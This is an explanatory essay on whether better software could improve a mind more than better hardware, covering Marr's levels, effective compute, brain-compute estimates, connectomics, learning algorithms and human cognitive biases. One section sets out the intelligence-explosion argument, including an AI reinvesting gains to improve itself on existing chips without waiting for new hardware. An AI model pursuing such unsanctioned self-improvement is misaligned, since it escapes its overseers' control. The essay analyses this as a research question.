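# Returns to Software Design: Could Better Software Improve a Mind More Than Better Hardware?

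## What does it mean to improve a mind's software rather than its hardware?

Cognitive scientists commonly treat a mind as a system that processes information, whether in a brain or a computer. On that view, a mind can become more capable through better hardware, meaning more or faster neurons or chips, or through better software, meaning a better organisation of the computation on the existing hardware. "Returns to software design" are the gains in capability from better software. Their size bears on the old question of whether the same neurons, arranged differently, could have made a much cleverer animal. It also bears on a newer dispute over whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly without new chips.

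A computer's hardware is its chips and memory, and its software is the instructions they carry out. The two are easy to tell apart, and the instructions can be replaced without touching the chips. A brain's hardware is its neurons (nerve cells) and synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other). Its software is harder to identify, and some researchers doubt that the word applies to brains at all.

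Software also has two parts, which improve in different ways. A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a brain or an AI system changes itself in response to experience. Learned content is the skills, knowledge and habits that this procedure produces. A child who masters long multiplication gains learned content, but the child's learning algorithm stays the same. A mutation that let the child master it from two examples instead of two hundred would improve the learning algorithm, and would probably help with many other things too. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through adjustable connections. Engineers write the learning algorithm, and the learned content is stored in the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection.

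The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio thought the learning algorithm was more important than what it learns. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, argued that someone who knows how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without understanding what the machine has learned. Modern AI supports this, though through the deep neural networks that Poggio dismissed in the same paper as "likely to be just a distraction". But people and animals learn so much from so few examples that Poggio thought a superior learning algorithm could not be the whole explanation, and that evolution must also have supplied a large stock of knowledge and assumptions. If so, a newborn's brain already holds content that no individual learned.

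### Marr's levels

The best-known framework for describing what the brain's software could be comes from vision researcher David Marr. Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976) proposed four levels for describing a nervous system, and Marr's later book *Vision* made a three-level version famous. Its computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents information and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

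Adding 27 and 15 shows the difference. At the computational level, addition pairs two numbers with their sum, which a shopkeeper wants in order to write a bill. At the algorithmic level, one can add column by column and carry the one, or count up from 27 fifteen times. At the implementation level, beads, transistors or neurons can carry out the steps. Both algorithms give 42, but counting takes fifteen steps and column addition takes two. For 2,700 and 1,500, counting takes 1,500 steps and column addition takes four. Someone who switches from counting to column addition makes a large software gain without changing their brain's hardware.

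"The brain's software" most naturally means the algorithmic level in Marr's scheme. Many algorithms can compute the same function, and the same algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware, which leaves room to redesign the software. But Marr and Poggio called the levels only "nearly independent", since the choice of algorithm depends partly on the available mechanisms, and those depend on the hardware. A procedure that suits billions of slow neurons working in parallel may work poorly on a chip, so which software is best depends on the machine running it.

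Poggio's 2012 revision added learning and evolution as levels above the old ones, and Poggio printed colleagues' objections with the paper. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was just another learning algorithm. Keith Nishihara replied that learning is not a separate level, because it has its own mathematical theory, algorithms and neural mechanisms. Nishihara's version seems tidier because it lets us describe both a learning algorithm and a learned skill, such as recognising shapes, at all three of Marr's levels.

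### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Improvements to software and hardware can be compared using compute, the amount of calculation a task takes. AI researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. A method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less compute to reach the same level of performance.

A task that needs 100 units of compute at a dollar a unit costs $100. If new chips deliver ten units per dollar, the task still needs 100 units but costs $10. If instead someone finds a method that needs only 10 units, the task costs $10 on the old chips. The gains multiply, so using the new method on the new chips takes 10 units at ten cents each and costs $1, a hundredth of the original price.

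Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If someone keeps the old chips but adopts the new method, $100 still buys 100 physical units, but they do the work that 1,000 would do with the old method. With the new chips as well, the same $100 does the work of 10,000.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built its economic model *GATE* (2025) on this product. A unit of effective compute costs 1/(H × S) dollars, where H is the number of FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides and S is the number of effective FLOP that each physical FLOP is worth. The model's example is Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 and performed about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar. A tenfold software gain would raise that to 10¹⁹ effective FLOP on the same chip.

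H and S stop being symmetric over time, as *GATE* also makes explicit. Better software raises the value of every chip already installed, whereas better chip designs help only with chips that people have yet to buy.

A system uses compute in training, when it learns, and in inference, when it applies what it has learned. Within limits, one can substitute for the other. Under one of the settings in *GATE*, giving a model a hundred times as much inference compute is equivalent to making its training run ten times larger. A mind that thinks longer about a problem is in this sense using more compute, while its hardware and software stay the same.

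A single multiplier can't accurately describe the benefit of better software, because some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they help more as the amount of compute grows. Adding in columns, for example, beats counting by a factor of 7.5 in the small sum and 375 in the large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that such improvements make the measured rate of software progress depend strongly on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. And if no amount of compute would let the old method reach the new level, there is no ratio to calculate.

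Improvements in training data are also hard to account for. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) counts data filtering as a software innovation, alongside technical changes to the network, because both let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so learning from less data also counts. According to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), better data mattered far more than most of the algorithmic changes of the preceding three years or so, and analyses that count only FLOP miss its contribution. That judgement is based on experience in the field rather than measurement.

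Better data improves what a mind learns without changing its chips, so it counts as a software improvement, like giving the same pupil better textbooks. But it should be counted separately from new algorithms, because a new algorithm needs an idea and some chips to test it on, while new data may need human experts or new experience of the world.

### When the wiring is the program

All of this assumes that we can distinguish the program from the machine, which is doubtful in a brain. A synapse is part of the machinery because it carries signals, but its strength also stores some of what the animal has learned. Learning therefore changes the machine itself, and nobody can separate the program from the brain.

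Ordinary computers are designed to keep software separate from hardware. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, places the border between them at the instruction set, the fixed list of operations that a type of processor can perform. Programmers write software that uses these operations, and manufacturers build chips that perform them, so the same program runs on any chip with that instruction set.

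In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described the opposite case. He imagined machines that learn by exploiting the quirks of their own components, such as unknown variations in the wiring. The weights such a machine learns "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", as Kleiner quotes him. Hinton called this mortal computation because "it dies with the hardware". Conventional software is immortal by comparison, since anyone can save a network's weights and load them onto another machine.

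*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) traces mortality to analog chips, which compute with the natural physics of their components instead of imitating the calculation digitally. Manufacturing leaves each chip slightly different, and because the learning algorithm works around the flaws of its own chip, the finished network is specialised to that chip. The main benefit of this approach is that it saves energy. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, note that moving data between a separate memory and the processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic on those data. A machine that computes where it stores its memories, as a brain does, avoids most of that energy use.

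Engineers of neuromorphic (brain-like) hardware regularly encounter the blurred line between hardware and software. *Neuromorphic Programming* (2024) states that in these devices the physical system and the computational model "are one and the same". *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023) still preserves much of the distinction by defining hardware as what fixes the set of all computations a machine could carry out, and software as the malleable part of what it does. Some cases remain ambiguous, such as reconfigurable chips, whose circuits users can rearrange, because a given configuration can be treated as part of the machine or as a program.

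The definition applies fairly well to a brain. The number of neurons, the speed of their signals and the energy supply are hardware. The learning rule and the pattern of connection strengths are software, since the same cells could hold many different patterns. A synapse that grows during learning is both, and any definition will probably have this problem. We can still ask how much better a brain could be if the same cells, with the same speed and energy, were arranged differently, which is enough for studying software returns.

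A mortal computation can't be copied as easily as ordinary software. How much harder it is to copy depends on how one reads Hinton, and Kleiner distinguishes a modest reading from a radical one. On the modest reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer fully knows, so someone who measured them all could presumably copy it. On the radical reading, the hardware does something that no standard program does, and a copy might be impossible even in principle. On either reading, people can in practice pass on a better way of thinking only through teaching and imitation, while a company can load improved weights onto all its compatible machines.

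### The intelligence explosion

The size of software gains matters so much in arguments about AI partly because software is easy to copy. The central argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

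Good expected steep returns around the human level, and thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), estimated that going from an average baby's latent intelligence to the baby Newton's would add a small percentage to the cost. These were guesses, and Good's predicted dates were wrong: 1978 in the 1962 essay, and probably before the end of the century in the later one. The argument depends on the returns but not on the dates.

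I. J. Good never separated the software route from the hardware route. In his 1962 essay, he credited the pace of AI research chiefly to programming techniques, because people could now modify programs "in minutes rather than weeks". But the machine in that essay improves itself by "becoming larger", and the one in his 1965 paper does so "by acquiring new equipment".

The distinction matters because software can be improved faster than hardware. A chip takes many months to design and manufacture, and a large increase in the number of chips may need new factories. According to *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming*, engineers can design and test an algorithm in a single day, though a large training run takes longer. If software gains are small, an intelligence explosion has to wait for new factories, but if they are large, much of it could happen on existing chips. This possibility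 is now called a software intelligence explosion.

For a long time, no one put Good's "unquestionably" to a proper quantitative test. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, posed it as an open question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If an AI puts its intellectual work into getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, how much additional intellectual work does it get back, and can the process keep going?

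Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first self-sustaining human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached the same multiple on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not offer this as evidence about AI, but it shows that the same return per round produces much faster growth when the rounds are shorter. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories.

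Yudkowsky set out three positions on the size of the return. The most sceptical is that most problems require exponentially more work for each further step, so w units of work yield a gain of only about log w. With logarithms to base 2, 1,024 units of work yield a gain of 10. Reinvesting that gain makes 1,034 units, which yield 10.014, so the process has in effect stopped. The middle position is based on the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially as intelligent people reinvested their discoveries, and it holds that AI would raise the growth rate gradually. The third position, which Yudkowsky favoured, is that this history is a poor guide, because people have never been able to enlarge their brains or rewrite the algorithms their neurons run, and an AI could do both.

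The disagreement depends on quantities that nobody had measured in 2013, and Yudkowsky conceded that researchers did not understand well how hard it is to improve cognitive algorithms. Later researchers have reduced the software part of the question to a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Yudkowsky expected this kind of reinvestment from machines rather than brains because, he said, brains consist of "giant masses of undocumented spaghetti code", meaning tangled code that is very hard to read and even harder to edit.

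## Why is the brain's software less understood than its hardware?

Yudkowsky's complaint about undocumented code concerns the brain's software. Neuroscientists have documented the hardware fairly well. They have counted the cells, timed the signals and measured the energy supply. But they can describe the algorithms the cells carry out in only a few places, mostly close to the senses and the muscles.

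### The measured brain

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly as many other cells. A typical neuron forms between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre, the axon, to the synapses at its end. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists call the size of that effect the synaptic weight, and it works much like a weight in an artificial neural network.

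Brain signals are slow compared with a computer's. Spikes travel at about one metre per second in thin axons and about 100 in thick ones with a fatty insulating sheath. Some human neurons can fire more than 300 times a second, but a modern chip runs through about a billion cycles a second.

Most neurons fire far less often than they could, because spikes use energy and the whole brain runs on about 20 watts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reports a calculation that if neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. He estimates that neurons across the brain average 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

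Even these basic figures have needed large corrections, though better counting can fix such errors. Textbooks long gave a ratio of ten glial cells (non-neuronal support cells) to every neuron in the brain, until better counts showed it was about one to one. Some older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed that neurons spike 100 times a second, which is 100 to 1,000 times Carlsmith's figure.

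### How much compute would match the brain?

Carlsmith collected the figures for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. He considered four methods and drew on conversations with more than 30 experts.

The mechanistic method, which Carlsmith trusted most, adds up the computation done by the brain's parts. If 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. In the simplest model, each arrival adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per arrival for complications such as the way a spike's effect builds and fades. The total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Separate estimates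 for learning, and for working out when each neuron fires, fell in about the same range.

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up the computation they use to estimate the whole brain's. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), applies it to a network that classifies images. Running that network on ten images a second takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. In the middle case, Carlsmith assumed that fully matching human performance would take 100 times as much, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. This gives between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith called these inputs "very made-up", and other guesses gave results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Estimates based on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, ranged from 10¹² to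 10²⁰.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Under this principle, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. This isn't a strict ceiling for the brain, which may not use operations that erase bits the way FLOP do. The last method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. One comparison gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ and another gave 10¹⁴ or less, but Carlsmith did not check either.

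Overall, Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to perform the brain's tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance they require more than 10²¹. The H100, Epoch AI's example chip, performs about 10¹⁵. If Carlsmith is right, many companies already own a chip that calculates fast enough, though it would also need enough memory and fast data transfer.

Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, which may be far more than the minimum. Similarly, counting the bricks in an old bridge shows that 100,000 are enough to span the river, but not whether a better design would need only 20,000.

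Ignorance of the software also accounts for much of the range. In the mechanistic estimate, uncertainty about the number of synapses and their activity contributes a factor of 100, and uncertainty about how much of what happens at a synapse matters to the computation contributes another 100. Carlsmith showed how large the error can be by applying the same method to a V100, an older Nvidia chip. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second, so assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Its real capacity is about 10¹⁴, or 200,000 times less. The estimate is far too high even though the transistor count is correct, because one useful operation takes many transistors working together.

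### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. It is much more informative than a count of them. To make one, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from slice to slice. AI now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

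Biologists published the first wiring map of a whole nervous system in 1986, after more than a dozen years of work. It covered *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no one had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. The map included no direct measurement of each synapse's strength, and it left out the chemical signals that spread between cells not connected by synapses.

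In 2024, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* presented a map of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, an animal that navigates over distances and forms long-term memories. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, the finished map has 139,255 neurons and about 2.7 million connections, not counting the weakest. The map doesn't include recordings of the neurons' activity, so it doesn't show how quickly each one responds or what makes it fire. It also covers only one fly. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared it with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain and found that the strong connections were mostly the same, but that connection weights were "surprisingly variable". One fly had almost twice as many cells of a type needed for learning and memory as the other. With so few brains to compare, it is hard to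 tell which details belong to the fly's program and which come from chance during growth or from one fly's experiences.

In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), Bae, Baptiste and colleagues recorded the activity of neurons in a living mouse as it watched videos, then mapped the anatomy of the same cubic millimetre of its brain. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that the dataset contains about 500 million synapses and recordings from more than 70,000 neurons. But axons also enter the cube from the rest of the brain, and the map cannot show where their signals began. The recordings capture what the cells did, but fall short of showing how strong each synapse was or which chemicals were adjusting it.

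The largest map by number of neurons dates from September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the complete central nervous system of a male fly, including the nerve cord that controls its body, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. (The female map's figure of 2.7 million counts connected pairs of neurons, and a pair can share many synapses.) A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons. Researchers are also mapping the brain of the larval zebrafish. Because the larva is transparent, they can record activity across its brain before slicing it. One of these projects also records molecular cell types, which should fill in some of the missing chemistry.

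None of these maps shows how experience changes synapses. Electron microscopy requires dead tissue, so a connectome captures a nervous system at one moment. It may contain much of what the animal had learned by then. In the terms of the previous section, it is an incomplete copy of the learned content and lacks most of the learning algorithm.

### Neuroscience on a known machine

More complete data might not be enough either. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on a chip that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502. It was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which gave a perfect connectome, accurate enough to run old games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated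 three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, as a neuroscientist might study the behaviours of an animal.

They first imitated lesion studies, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from what an animal can no longer do without it. They disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple functions, such as helping to add two numbers, that only that game used as it started, but a careless investigator could have concluded that some were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

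Other standard methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, much as neurons in the visual system respond to particular sights, but they had no direct role in setting that brightness. Activity averaged over patches of the chip had brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between parts identified some links correctly but missed others. The most successful method, which looks for a few underlying patterns in the activity of all the transistors, picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory.

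None of the methods recovered the organisation that engineering students learn. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic, and then starts again. That account is roughly what Marr meant by the algorithmic level. The simulation did not require it, so a complete copy of a mind's wiring could run without anyone knowing how to improve it.

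How far this applies to brains is open to dispute. Jonas and Kording themselves listed many differences: neurons are slower, noisier and more varied than transistors, have far more inputs, and evolved instead of being designed by a small team. Their experiment was also crude. They simulated only the start of each game, and conceded that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Another difference seems more serious. A games console stores each game's instructions outside the processor, so the processor is the wrong place to look for *Donkey Kong*, whereas a brain holds much of its program in its own connections.

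That last objection does not apply to artificial neural networks, whose programs, like the brain's, lie in their connections. Researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment as often as they like. Yet, as Carlsmith points out, networks that perform complex tasks are difficult to interpret. This suggests that access alone would not be enough to understand the brain, even if the failures on the 6502 were partly due to the choice of chip.

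### The credit-assignment problem

The learning algorithm is the largest gap in the account of the brain's software. Suppose a tennis player hits a serve too long. Some of the player's 10¹⁴ or more synapses contributed to the mistake, and the next serve will improve only if the right ones change in the right direction. Working out which synapses to change, and by how much, is called the credit-assignment problem.

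Most artificial networks work out how to change each connection with backpropagation, a method that works backwards from the error. For example, in a chain of two connections with weights 2 and 3, an input of 1 becomes 2 after the first connection and 6 after the second. If the right answer is 5, the output is too high by 1. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by twice that amount, because the signal reaching it is 2. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by three times that amount, because the second connection triples whatever passes through it. Backpropagation calculates these rates and lowers each weight in proportion, here to 1.97 and 2.98, which brings the output to about 5.87. In symbols, each weight w changes by −η ∂E/∂w, where E is half the squared error and η, here 0.01, sets the size of the step.

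A computer can look up every number in that calculation. But the correct change to the first connection depends on the strength of the second, and a synapse has no obvious access to the strength of one further along. Spikes normally travel one way down an axon, so the brain would need a separate route to carry the error back.

The simplest proposals don't need such a route. Under a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. That information is available at the synapse, but it doesn't include whether the serve landed in. Three-factor rules therefore add a broadcast signal, such as a chemical released after success, which reinforces recently active synapses. Anthony Zador, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, expected this picture to be broadly correct. However, the signal also reaches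 active synapses that had nothing to do with the success, and only many repetitions can separate them from those that contributed.

Perturbation rules have a similar weakness. Under these rules, the brain makes small random changes, keeps those that precede a reward and drops those that precede a punishment. This could work in principle, but it takes longer in larger networks. The neuroscientist Blake Richards told Carlsmith that people learn from less data than such a rule would need.

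Richards preferred the idea that the brain uses a learning method about as efficient as backpropagation. In some models of such a method, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs handle the error signal separately from ordinary signals. Others send the error back through feedback connections whose weights need not match the forward ones exactly, which removes part of the difficulty. Konrad Kording and Barak Pearlmutter also gave Carlsmith estimates of learning compute that fit this type of rule. Sceptics consider the search misguided. David Pfau, a machine-learning researcher, compared theories of how the brain does backpropagation to the luminiferous aether, the medium that physicists once believed carried light.

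Carlsmith found no consensus in 2020 on how the brain learns, and researchers have had trouble designing experiments that distinguish between the candidate explanations. In a dish, they can reliably make a synapse change according to which of its two neurons fired first, with a precision of a few milliseconds, but there is limited direct evidence that this happens in living brains.

According to Januszewski and Jain, the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain as of 2026 covers one small circuit in the elephantnose fish. The fish senses its surroundings through electric fields, and its own electric pulses would drown out everything else if its brain did not learn to predict and cancel them. The model comes from researchers at Columbia University, who mapped part of the circuit and found that it always pairs cells that change quickly with cells that change slowly.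 According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells* (2026), the fast cells learn sooner but pick up random noise, and the slow ones provide stability. The fish's problem is much easier than the tennis player's, though, because its brain produces the pulse and so has a reliable cue for when the interference will come.

### Where parts of the program are known

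Neuroscientists have had some success in understanding the brain's software. The best-known example involves dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release widely through the brain. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal such as a light came before the juice, the neurons fired in response to the light instead of the juice. If no juice came, the neurons fired less than normal at the moment the juice was due.

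This pattern matches a quantity from a learning algorithm that computer scientists had already developed, the reward-prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward the animal expects from a given situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If an unexpected drop of juice is worth 1, δ is 1. If the animal fully expected the drop, δ is 0, and if an expected drop fails to arrive, δ is −1. The learner adjusts its expectations in proportion to δ. Later recordings found dopamine neurons that also respond to movement and novelty, and some researchers dispute the theory, but it remains one of the best matches between a brain signal and a known algorithm. Dopamine could also supply the broadcast signal in a three-factor rule. The theory doesn't solve credit assignment, because a single number sent to millions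 of synapses doesn't show how much each one contributed to the error.

In the fly's visual system, wiring has been more informative than the microprocessor experiment might suggest. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network with the same connections as the fly's motion-detecting circuits. It had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. This left only 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. They set these by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

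They then compared the trained networks with 26 earlier studies of real fly neurons. Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the networks taken together were right about all 32. They also correctly identified the two families of cells, T4 and T5, that detect the direction of movement. Predicting both properties well required both the detailed wiring and training on the task. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted brightness preferences well but direction preferences badly. Networks that had only the connections between cell types, without the detailed wiring, did poorly even after training.

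This is strong evidence that a connectome can reveal part of a program, at least where scientists already know what the program is for. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) went further, using fly wiring to predict that six little-studied cell types help the fly see shapes, which experiments can now test. But the fly's visual system is close to the eye, its structure repeats across the visual field, and researchers had studied its motion detection for decades. For most circuits deeper in a brain, no one knows which task to train a model on. Lappalainen and colleagues also used standard AI training methods to find their model's unknown numbers, so the model explains how the finished circuit works but not how a brain learns.

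### What ignorance allows us to conclude

The brain's software could be far from the best possible or already close to it, and our poor understanding of it makes neither more likely. A mechanic would be in the same position with a car whose bonnet is welded shut. The mechanic could weigh the car and measure its fuel consumption, but without seeing the engine couldn't tell whether the best possible engine of the same size would go ten times as far on a litre or only a few per cent farther.

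Even apparent waste in the brain is ambiguous. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can follow only about ten independent patterns. This might mean that a better design could do the same job with far fewer cells. Or it might mean that single neurons are so unreliable that the brain has to average over many of them, in which case the redundancy is a sensible response to poor hardware. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the neurons are computing.

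Our poor understanding of the brain's software makes it hard to edit. It is less of an obstacle to building a better program from scratch, because engineers can train a machine without understanding what it learns, as Poggio argued. So the claim that software gains are large needs its own evidence, either that the brain's methods fall well short of the best possible or that a different design has done better with the same resources.

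## Is the brain's software close to the best possible?

The answer depends on what the software is for, what hardware it runs on and what environment it works in. Natural selection favoured brains that helped hunter-gatherers leave descendants, and those brains had to run on slow neurons and scarce food. People who ask whether AI could have better software than the brain are usually thinking of science and engineering, done on fast chips with plenty of electricity. The brain's software could be close to the best possible for helping hunter-gatherers leave descendants and still be poor for doing science and engineering on chips.

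Participants in this debate often judge the brain's design by different standards without noticing. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who defends the design in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), uses Pareto optimality. A design is Pareto-optimal if no change can improve one of its qualities without making another worse. Larger wings, for example, give an aircraft more lift but also more drag at high speed. A glider and a fighter jet could both be Pareto-optimal, even though the jet is much faster. Likewise, even if the brain is Pareto-optimal, a mind built for research might do much better at research by giving up something that a hunter-gatherer needed.

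### Perception

The best evidence that some of the brain's software is close to ideal comes from experiments on perception. Suppose you hold a small block while looking at it, and your eyes and fingers give slightly different impressions of its height. Statistics provides a best way to combine them, which is to average the two and give more weight to the more reliable one. If σ is the typical size of each sense's error, and the errors are independent, the ideal weight for vision is

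w(vision) = (1/σ²(vision)) / (1/σ²(vision) + 1/σ²(touch))

If vision is typically wrong by 1 mm and touch by 2 mm, vision should get a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. When vision gives 56 mm and touch gives 53 mm, the best estimate is 55.4 mm. Its typical error is about 0.9 mm, slightly better than vision alone. If fog raised vision's typical error to 4 mm, the weights would swap and the best estimate would fall to 53.6 mm.

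In a 2002 paper in *Nature*, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people do this. Volunteers judged the height of a virtual ridge, which they saw as a pattern of dots in depth and felt between finger and thumb through motorised devices that pushed back like a solid object. Ernst and Banks first measured how precisely people judged height with each sense alone, adding different amounts of noise to the picture, and used these measurements to calculate the ideal weights. They then let people use both senses, but made the seen and felt heights differ by a few millimetres so that the judgements would show which sense had more influence. As the picture became noisier, people relied less on vision and more on touch, by almost exactly the predicted amount. Their judgements with both senses were also about as precise as the formula allows.

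This match is impressive because the formula has no adjustable numbers once each sense has been measured on its own. But the ideal takes the noise in each sense as given, so the experiment can't show whether better software could get a more precise height from the same light reaching the eye. The calculation is also simple, since a weighted average of two numbers takes only a few steps on any hardware. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison (2018) reviewed experiments on other perceptual decisions and found many in which people fell short of the statistical ideal, for instance by misjudging how confident they should be.

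Young children don't combine sight and touch this way. Monica Gori and colleagues (2008) found that children let one sense dominate until they are about eight, even when the other is more reliable. So the near-ideal weighting seems to be partly content learned over years of practice. It is better evidence of what the brain's learning algorithm can achieve with unlimited practice than of how quickly the algorithm learns.

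### Arithmetic, logic and bias

People do much worse at tasks that humans have only recently had reason to perform. Yudkowsky considers it fair to criticise the brain's design because most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. The calculation takes nine single-digit multiplications and some addition. In the minute a person might spend on it, a computer with the power Carlsmith thought sufficient to match the brain would perform about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, so almost none of the brain's capacity is applied to the problem.

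Chess is a milder case. Yudkowsky was impressed that Garry Kasparov, examining about two moves a second, could compete with IBM's Deep Blue, which examined many millions. Kasparov must have been using a large part of his brain to recognise patterns. Yet a later program, Deep Rybka 3, played far better than Kasparov using 2.8 billion operations a second, less than 1/300,000 of Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

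These examples show that the brain is inefficient at particular tasks, but a specialised program can always leave out everything its task doesn't need. Cannell argues that most of the human cortex is useless for Go, a board game whose rules a tiny network can predict perfectly, so a small, fast network has the advantage. Similarly, Kasparov's brain could do things a chess program didn't need to do, such as hold a conversation and cross a road. A fairer criticism is that the brain can't temporarily reassign its idle parts to multiplication, as a computer can. This is partly a hardware limitation, because a brain's wiring is also its program.

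Yudkowsky's other example is the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4, though the 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its back. So a brain with about 10¹⁴ synapses often fails a problem that a few lines of code could solve.

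However, how well people do depends heavily on what the puzzle is about. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to check whether anyone drinking beer was under the legal age. Most correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the under-age person, though the logic is the same. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater (1994) argued that even the usual mistake comes from a sensible habit of treating a logic puzzle as an investigation, which is the kind of problem people usually face. Suppose a doctor suspects that a certain berry causes a rash, in a town where few people eat the berry and few have a rash. Asking the people with rashes what they ate, which is like turning over the 4, is a good use of the doctor's time. Asking everyone with healthy skin, which is like turning over the 7, would take weeks and probably find nobody who had eaten the berry.

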